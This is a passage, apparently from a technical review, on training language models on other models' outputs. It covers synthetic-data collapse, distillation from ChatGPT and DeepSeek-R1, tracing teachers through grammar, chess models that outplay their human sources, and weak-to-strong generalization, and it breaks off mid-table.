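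Filtering can also remove useful failures. If only finished proofs and working code get through, later models see few of the dead ends and corrections that led to them. Riis suggests that this helps the models imitate finished work but may make it harder to learn to search for a solution or fix a mistake.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed the long-run effect of repeated filtering. In their model, a developer draws many outputs and selects one at random, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. The next generation learns the distribution of selected outputs perfectly, so the techniques' shares don't drift by chance. If the better technique earns a reward 0.1 higher than the worse one, the ratio of better to worse outputs grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5 per cent, each generation.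 Starting at 5 per cent of outputs, the better technique reaches half after about 30 generations and 95 per cent after about 60. If the worse technique earns the higher reward, the better one declines in the same way.

With a single reward, the model eventually produces only the outputs that score highest. Falahati and colleagues show that alternating between two rewards can prevent this. Suppose the developer uses reward A 70 per cent of the time and reward B 30 per cent, and each boosts the other's top-scoring outputs at most a tenth as much as its own. The share of outputs that score highest under A then eventually stays between 67 and 78 per cent. If the conditions of the proof hold, outputs that are not close to the best under either reward disappear. Using two rewards preserves some variety, but it doesn't protect a good technique that scores too low under both.

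Which outputs survive also depends on who does the selecting. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a company filters the training data and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. If the company and the public both rate some of the same outputs highest, only those survive. Otherwise, the company determines which outputs remain possible, and the public can only choose among them.

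They also ran the loop with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When the simulated company and public both preferred four-word responses, the model's average response length reached four words within ten rounds. Their preference produced this change, even though being four words long doesn't make a response good.

Gilestro shows the same danger in a simulated population of problem-solvers. When he scored them on agreeing with one another instead of on answering correctly, they converged confidently on a poor solution. He acknowledges that this outcome was built into the scoring rule.

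### Where the dispute stands

The papers on the two sides of the collapse debate contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues warned about indiscriminate use of generated text, and their own results improved when they kept some real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed how the data builds up. Researchers still dispute which set-up better describes how developers train models, and how much damage remains when developers keep real data.

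Estimates of how much real data is required vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Gilestro's simulation needed about 5 per cent real data to preserve 95 per cent of diversity, and his image generator needed about 10 per cent to keep all thirty kinds of digit. He contrasts this with a theoretical result for regression, where the best mixture is about 60 per cent real. That mixture minimises average prediction error, whereas he measured which items survive. He also cites a proof that any fixed proportion of synthetic data, however small, can prevent a model from matching one trained on real data alone, even as the dataset grows. A lineage can therefore avoid collapse and still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data.

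Recent experiments suggest that repeated training on generated text rarely amplifies a language model's traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, hopelessness or pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and then repeatedly fine-tuned them on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the traits held steady or faded, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse. In their own work, Vo and colleagues found that a different trait was still present, though weaker, after ten generations.

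This is reassuring about odd habits that might otherwise grow with each round, but it is weaker evidence about rare skills. Each round in the experiment by Roe and colleagues restarted from the base model, which limits how far errors can build up. They also counted a trait as changed only if its strength moved by at least 15 points out of 100, so they might have missed the loss of something that a model did 5 per cent of the time. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would start many lineages with a better technique at the same low share, filter the data in half of them, and count how many still used the technique several generations later.

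## Students of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1: whether style or skill was copied

The idealised students in the last section reproduced whatever they saw, so they differed from their teachers only by chance. Real students pick up some parts of a teacher's behaviour much more readily than others. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its responses and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model, one of these, had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined whether students like these had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

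### The imitation of ChatGPT

They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged about 70 per cent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

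Benchmarks gave a much less flattering result. On exam questions, programming problems and factual questions, the students did no better than the pretrained models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, whereas a larger pretrained model did. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a benchmark on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
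|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers only | 22 | 27 |

Formatting may explain some of the drop in the second row. The benchmark accepts only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a chatty paragraph could score nothing, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data clashed with the tests. Even if so, the broad conversations added no measurable knowledge. The third row shows the result of training on about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark, so imitation could improve factual answers when the data concentrated on them.

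Training on the broad conversations did change how the students wrote. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13 per cent of the time before imitation and 81 per cent after 150 million tokens of imitation data. The correlation between the lengths of its answers and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57 per cent of LLaMA's outputs before imitation and in 99 per cent after only 20 million tokens. When asked about a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, one student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but Gudibande and colleagues judged its answer completely inaccurate.

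A confident tone is easier to learn than a fact because nearly every response in the data has that tone, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all. The imitation data was also about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, and Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on what it has already learned.

Training on a teacher model's answers can lead a student model to guess, even if the teacher does not. Suppose the teacher can correctly answer 90 per cent of the questions on a subject and responds "I don't know" to the rest, while the student can correctly answer only 40 per cent. Half of the training examples are then confident answers that the student has no basis for giving. Nothing in the text distinguishes these examples, so the student can learn to answer nine questions in ten, and it will have to guess at many new ones. Gudibande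 and colleagues give this argument, which they credit partly to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a reason to avoid teaching new facts through fine-tuning. They did not measure guessing separately from other errors.

Confident guessing is inferior to admitting ignorance if the measure is accuracy. A developer who selected students by the crowd workers' ratings would have kept those that sounded most like ChatGPT, whether or not their answers were true.

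Some of what the students copied was useful. They produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. This is some evidence against Anthropic's prediction that distilled models won't keep their teachers' safeguards, although avoiding toxic text is a much easier test than resisting deliberate misuse.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

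Imitation produced much larger gains in skill two years later. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working (a reasoning trace) before it answers. DeepSeek trained it to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The company also fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, without applying reinforcement learning to them (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

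The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
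| R1 student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

An AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong, so an authoritative tone can't explain these scores. The students had learned to solve problems. The smallest solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and programming. Science questions depend heavily on stored facts, which may be why they were harder for such a small model.

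Several things had changed since 2023, and no experiment here separates their effects. The pretrained models were better, and there was more training data. Even at 1,000 tokens per sample, R1's students would have seen five times as much text as the largest ChatGPT dataset contained. The tests also matched the kind of reasoning the traces demonstrated, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that narrow imitation works better than broad imitation.

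The traces probably mattered too. Habits such as checking a result or trying another approach recur across thousands of traces, so a student can pick them up as easily as a tone of voice. Unlike a tone of voice, these habits also help the student solve problems it has never seen, so part of the style that R1's students copied was also skill.

### When imitation is the cheaper route

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do as well by learning from its own attempts as by training on R1's outputs. It put Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the R1 student of the same size. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 40.2 and 57.2 per cent. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500,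 an easier set of mathematics problems, where the scores were 91.6 and 94.3 per cent.

It makes sense that imitation helped most on hard problems. To train R1, DeepSeek's algorithm sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt by how far its reward stood above or below the group's average:

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If all 16 attempts are wrong, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and one that solves it 0.1 per cent of the time has a 1.6 per cent chance. A student of R1 gets a complete solution to learn from, so it doesn't have to find one by chance.

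DeepSeek's early experience fits this. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Size was not the only factor, since another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 per cent through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for its conventionally fine-tuned version.

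The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1. A developer that can get R1's outputs avoids that cost, like a copier in Rogers' model, but none of R1's students in the table matched R1, though students in other settings sometimes outperform their teachers. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper similarly concludes that distillation is economical but that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

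The comparison also tests only one way of doing reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates DAPO, another model built on Qwen2.5-32B, which averaged 93.6 per cent on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 91.4 for the R1 student. A third model, whose reinforcement learning may have used questions that were too easy, averaged 85.1. These tests are easier than AIME, and the two-point gap between DAPO and the R1 student is small, because the same R1 student scored four points lower on MATH-500 here than in DeepSeek's own evaluation. Still, DeepSeek's result doesn't show that imitation beats reinforcement learning in general.

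A developer can also use reinforcement learning after distillation, which DeepSeek expected would improve its students substantially. This is close to what Enquist's critical learners do.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

R1's success might suggest always choosing the strongest teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that this can backfire for small students. They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. One comparison set long traces from a reasoning model against short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The other set a teacher with 72 billion parameters against one with 3 billion. These are the results for five of the Qwen2.5 students:

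| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long traces than with shorter ones, while larger students did better with long traces. Only the smallest students did worse with the large teacher, and at 1.5 billion parameters the difference was less than one point.

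One reason may be that small models make more mistakes per step. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a 20-step solution is entirely correct 82 per cent of the time and a 200-step solution 13 per cent. Long traces therefore help only if the student also learns to catch its errors. But Li and colleagues found that the words whose probability rank changed most during training were mainly stylistic ones such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small student can learn to write "wait" where its teacher would without learning to find the mistake. It then only appears to check its work carefully, much as students of ChatGPT only appeared authoritative.

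Two differences may explain why DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters did well at mathematics after learning from long traces. It had over a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues' students, and it began as a model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that long traces put mathematical specialists at less of a disadvantage than general models of the same size. They also found that the student with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than with either kind alone.

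Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, raised a more basic problem. They repeated the experiment with the same data and added the students' scores from before distillation. The students had already been through instruction training and were good at mathematics, and in most cases distillation made them worse. The original comparison was therefore often between students that had both got worse, by different amounts. They leave the cause open and list forgetting and a clash of styles among the possibilities.

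They also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes the stronger teacher's main advantage, which is solving more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran new tests in which each student learned from everything its teacher got right. They chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were well ahead of the students, and distillation now usually helped. Among the tasks where it helped consistently, there was some sign that small students learned better from a smaller teacher in 8 out of 11, but some sign that they learned better from short solutions than from long traces in only 2 out of 10. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better.

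Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough. Still, they suggest that a developer should first check that distillation improves the student at all, and then prefer the more accurate teacher if the difference is large. The benefit of a stronger teacher seems to come mostly from the extra problems it solves. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restricted the data to problems both teachers solved, most of that benefit disappeared.

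### Excess length and other habits in the traces

Reasoning traces can also contain a lot of unnecessary work. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that large reasoning models overthink easy problems, and that small students can get much worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning data.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models solve the same problem. The problem is to count the fresh flowers in 18 vases of nine flowers each, when a third of the vases have three wilted flowers each. Llama 3.3 found the answer, 144, in four short steps. Qwen-3-8B also found it, but wrote it more than ten times in its reasoning as it repeatedly checked the sum and returned to readings of the question that it had already rejected.

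Rechecking of this kind is inferior if the measure includes the number of tokens, since a much shorter solution gives the same answer. A filter that judges only accuracy, and so keeps every correct solution, would let it through. The ChatGPT experiment showed that students pick up the length of their teacher's answers. But a long trace isn't always a flaw. R1 used under 7,000 tokens on the simpler problems from a set of mathematics competitions and over 18,000 on the hardest.

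A teacher model's developer can sometimes remove a habit before any student is trained on its outputs. R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance, so whether the mixing counts as inferior depends on whether a developer values readability or performance more.

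### A coding agent that works like its teacher

Students can also inherit the order in which a teacher does things. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) studied SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent fine-tuned on rollouts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's actions include searching code, reading and editing files, and running tests. She compared 284 of the teacher's rollouts with 498 of the student's on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

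The student used every type of action the teacher used and shared its most distinctive sequence, creating a file and immediately running a test. Oderinwale compared agents using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two agents choose actions with the same frequencies and 1 if they have no actions in common. The divergence between teacher and student was 0.25, compared with an average of 0.52 between different generations of models from the same family and 0.53 for the same model in two different software frameworks. The student therefore worked more like its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, than different generations from one family worked like each other on average, although this is only one pair of models.

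The student's choices were also more predictable. Their entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions, was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's, equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. Model collapse begins with a loss of variety, but here the loss did no obvious harm, since the student's successful rollouts had lower entropy than its failed ones.

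Oderinwale suggests that closer mimicry might help distilled agents succeed, but the evidence is thin. The student's rollouts shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use when it fixed the bug and 0.193 when it failed. Such a small gap could arise simply because easy bugs allow a standard procedure. The study also did not train the same student on a different procedure, which would be necessary to tell whether the teacher's way of working is better or worse than an alternative. So far, nobody has shown that this recognisable habit is inferior.

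### Recognising a teacher by its grammar

Jang and colleagues studied a more superficial kind of inheritance. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech, so "let me compute" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. It then counts sequences of three to five labels and measures how close a student's counts are to those of each possible teacher. Some teachers' writing resembles that of all the others, so SCOUT also subtracts each teacher's average distance to the other candidates.

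In a controlled test, SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified none of the remaining models as the teacher. It was much less reliable when the list included models closely related to the teacher.

Most of the patterns are harmless. One Llama model headed its paragraphs "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and in 140 of 200 responses another wrote that it hoped its answer was correct. Such phrases use a few tokens, but nothing in the study suggests that they make the answers worse. Like the coding agent's habits, they identify the teacher but have not been shown to be inferior.

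They make it possible to follow an inherited habit through later training. Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models that other developers had built from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training, such as reinforcement learning, without any new text from R1. SCOUT still traced all twelve to R1. The habit showed no clear sign of fading. Seven of the models were closer to R1's grammar than the R1 students they came from on one set of mathematics problems, and three were closer on another. A reward for correct answers puts little pressure on a model's phrasing, so the habit can persist for as long as nothing acts against it. However, these results show the habit persisting within a single model's training, not along a lineage.

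Training students on a second teacher's responses quickly removed the grammatical pattern left by the first. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned each of 18 students on 800 responses from a second teacher, separately for each of the two alternatives, which produced 36 models. SCOUT attributed 16 of the 36 to the second teacher after 40 responses, 33 after 120, and all of them from 200 onwards. In a repeat of the experiment, SCOUT could no longer identify the first teacher by the end of training, even when the second was removed from the list of candidates. The experiments tracked only grammar, so a working habit such as needless rechecking might take longer to remove.

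The students' accuracy changed along with their grammar. When the second teacher's students had started out stronger, median accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks. When they had started out weaker, it fell by 10.5 points on one benchmark and 13.6 on the other. A developer could therefore use a few hundred responses from another teacher to replace an unwanted style, but the model would probably lose some skill if that teacher were weaker.

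## Chess models and weakly supervised models: students that outperform flawed teachers

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, training on a weaker teacher's responses lowered the students' accuracy. But a student trained only on its teachers' behaviour can also outperform every one of them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed with chess in *Transcendence*.

### Models that outplayed the players they learned from

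They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on human games from the website Lichess. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The records included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

Lichess rates chess players by their results, with higher ratings for stronger players. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

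The models' playing strength depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software draws from a model's probabilities. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperatures close to 0, the software nearly always chooses the most probable option.

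At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model capped at 1000 was therefore 450 to 500 points stronger than the best players in its data, enough to score more than 90 per cent against them under the usual rating formula. Neither model beat its cap at a temperature of 1. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap even at low temperature.

### Scattered errors cancel and shared errors become fixed

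The extra strength comes from always choosing the players' most common move instead of sampling from all their moves. Suppose a position offers eleven moves, and 40 per cent of players choose the best one. The rest split evenly among the other ten, so each of those gets 6 per cent. A model that has learned these shares perfectly and samples from them at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, just like the players. If it always picks the most common move, it plays the best move every time.

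Now suppose that 40 per cent still choose the best move but 45 per cent make the same mistake, with the remaining 15 per cent scattered over the other nine moves. The commonest move is now the mistake, so a model that always takes the commonest move is wrong every time. The table shows how often the model plays the best move in each case:

| Temperature | Errors scattered | Most errors shared |
|---|---|---|
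| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 44% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 24% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When most errors are shared, lowering the temperature slightly still helps a little, because it removes the scattered errors. Lowering it further mostly makes the shared mistake more common.

If the next student trains on games that this model generated at a temperature close to 0, its data will contain only one move for this position. The scattered errors disappear after a single generation, but the shared mistake becomes fixed because the better move is no longer in the data. In genetic drift, a move with a 40 per cent share would take over in 40 per cent of lineages, whereas here the most common move always takes over.

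Zhang and colleagues prove several results about an idealised student, which has unlimited data and can learn any pattern exactly. In their proofs, k experts provide the training examples, each expert is equally likely to respond to any given input, and no possible input is missing from the data. The student then learns the average of the experts' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, its expected reward R is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's:

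R(student) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k ≤ R(best expert)

In this setting, a student can outperform its best teacher only at a lower temperature. At temperatures close enough to 0, it does so if and only if its most probable outputs score higher on average than the best teacher's outputs.

Two kinds of data always meet that condition. One comes from a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. The other comes from several experts who are each right about different inputs and guess elsewhere. For example, suppose there are ten possible answers and two experts, each perfect on a different half of the questions. Each expert scores 55 per cent on average, including lucky guesses. Averaged across the two experts, the right answer to every question has a probability of 55 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent, so a student that always picks the most likely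 answer scores 100 per cent. Both proofs assume that errors are purely random, which rules out shared mistakes.

### How well the explanation fits real games

Human errors are not purely random, but some of them cancel out. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. By Stockfish's estimate, it also raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the benefit came from a few positions with much larger gains. This fits the way weak players tend to play reasonably and then lose by blundering at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of their blunders.

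Even at the lowest temperature, about 70 per cent of the model's moves differed from Stockfish's first choice. Many were probably good enough, but others may have been mistakes that most players at that level make, which lowering the temperature does not remove.

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its data was less diverse. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found less variety at each higher cap. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. This would mean that 1500 players share more of their mistakes than 1000 players do. That is plausible, but with only three caps it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as that 1500 might be about the highest rating a model of this size can reach without seeing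 the board.

They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors skill denoising, and study it alongside two other effects, skill selection and skill generalisation. They use simulated experts who each know different facts, and find that several aspects of data diversity help a model surpass its sources.

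### A strong student with one weak supervisor

A student with a single teacher can't rely on a crowd of players to correct one another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether such a student could rely on its own pretraining instead. The team, at OpenAI, was interested in how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of a human supervisor.

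They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. The performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment, a supervisor that classified images with 56.6 per cent accuracy trained a student that reached 64.2 per cent. The ceiling was 74.9 per cent, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42 per cent of the gap. A larger share doesn't always mean a more accurate student. Another student recovered 58 per cent of its gap but reached only 60.7 per cent accuracy, because its ceiling was lower.

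The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the size of the gain varied by task:

- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students with far more compute than their supervisors recovered over 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest often recovered more than half.
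- On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
- On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20.

Outperforming the supervisor is also a low standard. Fine-tuning on the weak labels made some of the chess students perform worse than the same pretrained model did without any fine-tuning.

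### How far the students copied their supervisor's mistakes

A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would perform no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues expected ordinary fine-tuning to produce such a student if it had unlimited data. With the data they had, the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes but not others.

In many cases, students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is a sign of copying. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and its student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, they must share a mistake on at least 10 per cent of questions. Some of these could be hard questions that the student would have got wrong anyway, but the students' accuracy during training also suggests copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose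 at first, then fell before it had seen all the data once.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

The kind of mistake in the labels matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong about different questions. When the errors were random, like the scattered mistakes of chess players, students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the errors quickly, because length is an easy pattern to learn. Errors that follow a pattern are like the mistakes that chess players share.

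In the most extreme test, every question ended with the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match the labels just by repeating it. The student recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues worry that human mistakes may also be easy for future models to predict, since those models learn from so much human text. Their own students had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, so the results may be too optimistic.

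Another reason for caution is that pretraining data probably contained human answers to questions like these. The student may mostly have learned from the labels which task to do, and acquired the skill itself from pretraining. The image experiment partly addresses this objection, because its students saw no classification labels in pretraining and still beat their supervisor.

### Stopping early and trusting the student's own answers

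Stopping training early can help because students learned much of what was useful before they learned the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. On reward modelling, it gained about 5 points over training to the end. But Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to identify the best moment, and a developer with only weak labels wouldn't have them. The figures therefore show how much harm the later training did, rather than what such a developer could achieve.

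The confidence loss is a remedy that needs no correct answers. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer

Here α is the weight on the student's own answer, which is rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The cut-off for rounding adjusts so that half of each batch of examples counts as yes, which suits tasks where half of the correct answers are yes. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student towards yes, but here its own answer outweighs the supervisor's label. α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, so that the student first learns what the task is.

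With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Students also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The method slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, and it can't help when the student's answer is confidently wrong, because it reinforces the student's mistake instead of the supervisor's. It also depends on knowing roughly how common each answer should be, so it suits yes-or-no questions better than essays or code.

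A simpler filter, which kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, helped less. It helped when about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70 to 80 per cent were correct.

Burns and colleagues also trained a chain of models in which each student was larger than its teacher. The smallest model labelled puzzles for the next size up, that model labelled new puzzles for the one after it, and so on through two intermediate sizes. On chess, this worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. The improvement was small on language tasks, and there was none on reward modelling. So passing labels through several models doesn't necessarily compound their mistakes, provided that each student can correct some of them.

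Another result suggests that a student model's internal activity can contain more accurate information than its answers show. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was 72 per cent accurate on the original pretrained model and 78 per cent accurate after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82 per cent. The probe on the weakly trained student was also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though its outputs still repeated some of the labels' errors.

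### What later work added

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student beats its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the size of the disagreement between student and teacher, and ε is a remainder that depends on the setting. If the teacher's error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and ε is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.07. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because ε is larger than the misfit when a student departs from its teacher at random.

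*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on what the student can achieve. The weak model has to be reasonably accurate and its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student should not be trained for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that much of the theory is abstract and doesn't guarantee that ordinary training methods would produce the student's gain over its teacher.

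Most explanations of how a student outperforms its teacher give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on what it can fit, or training that stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) questions whether the student needs one. It removes all three by starting with a student that can learn exactly the same functions as its teacher and that trains to convergence on fresh inputs.

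*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) seeks to make better use of weak supervision by identifying which questions the student can already answer. This addresses the main weakness of the confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's answer whether or not it is likely to be right.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that distilling a weak model directly into a strong one holds the student back and damages abilities it already has. The proposed method instead creates a teacher by taking the difference between two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and applying it to the strong student's base model. In principle, flaws that both weak models share should largely cancel out, whereas direct distillation would pass them on, but flaws that only the better model has would remain.

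### Learning from a teacher's estimate of the error

All of these methods still depend on the student disagreeing with its teacher where the teacher is wrong. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) instead changes what the teacher estimates. In its setting, the student must make predictions for unlabelled inputs. Correct, if noisy, labels exist for other inputs, which may be of a different kind. In the standard approach, the teacher learns from the labelled examples and predicts answers for the unlabelled ones, and the student trains to match those predictions.

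More data helps a student average out a teacher's random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias. Suppose a teacher's training method pulls every estimate towards zero, so that it always reports about 80 per cent of the true value. Where the true value is 10, more examples only bring the student's estimate closer to 8.

Residual-as-Teacher has the teacher estimate the student's error instead. In each round, developers compare the student's predictions with the correct labels, train the teacher to predict the differences (the residuals), and use it to estimate the student's errors on the unlabelled inputs. The student then corrects its predictions accordingly. If the student starts at 0, its prediction is 10 too low, but the biased teacher reports a shortfall of only 8:

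| Round | Student's prediction | True shortfall | Teacher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 9.92 | 0.08 | 0.064 |

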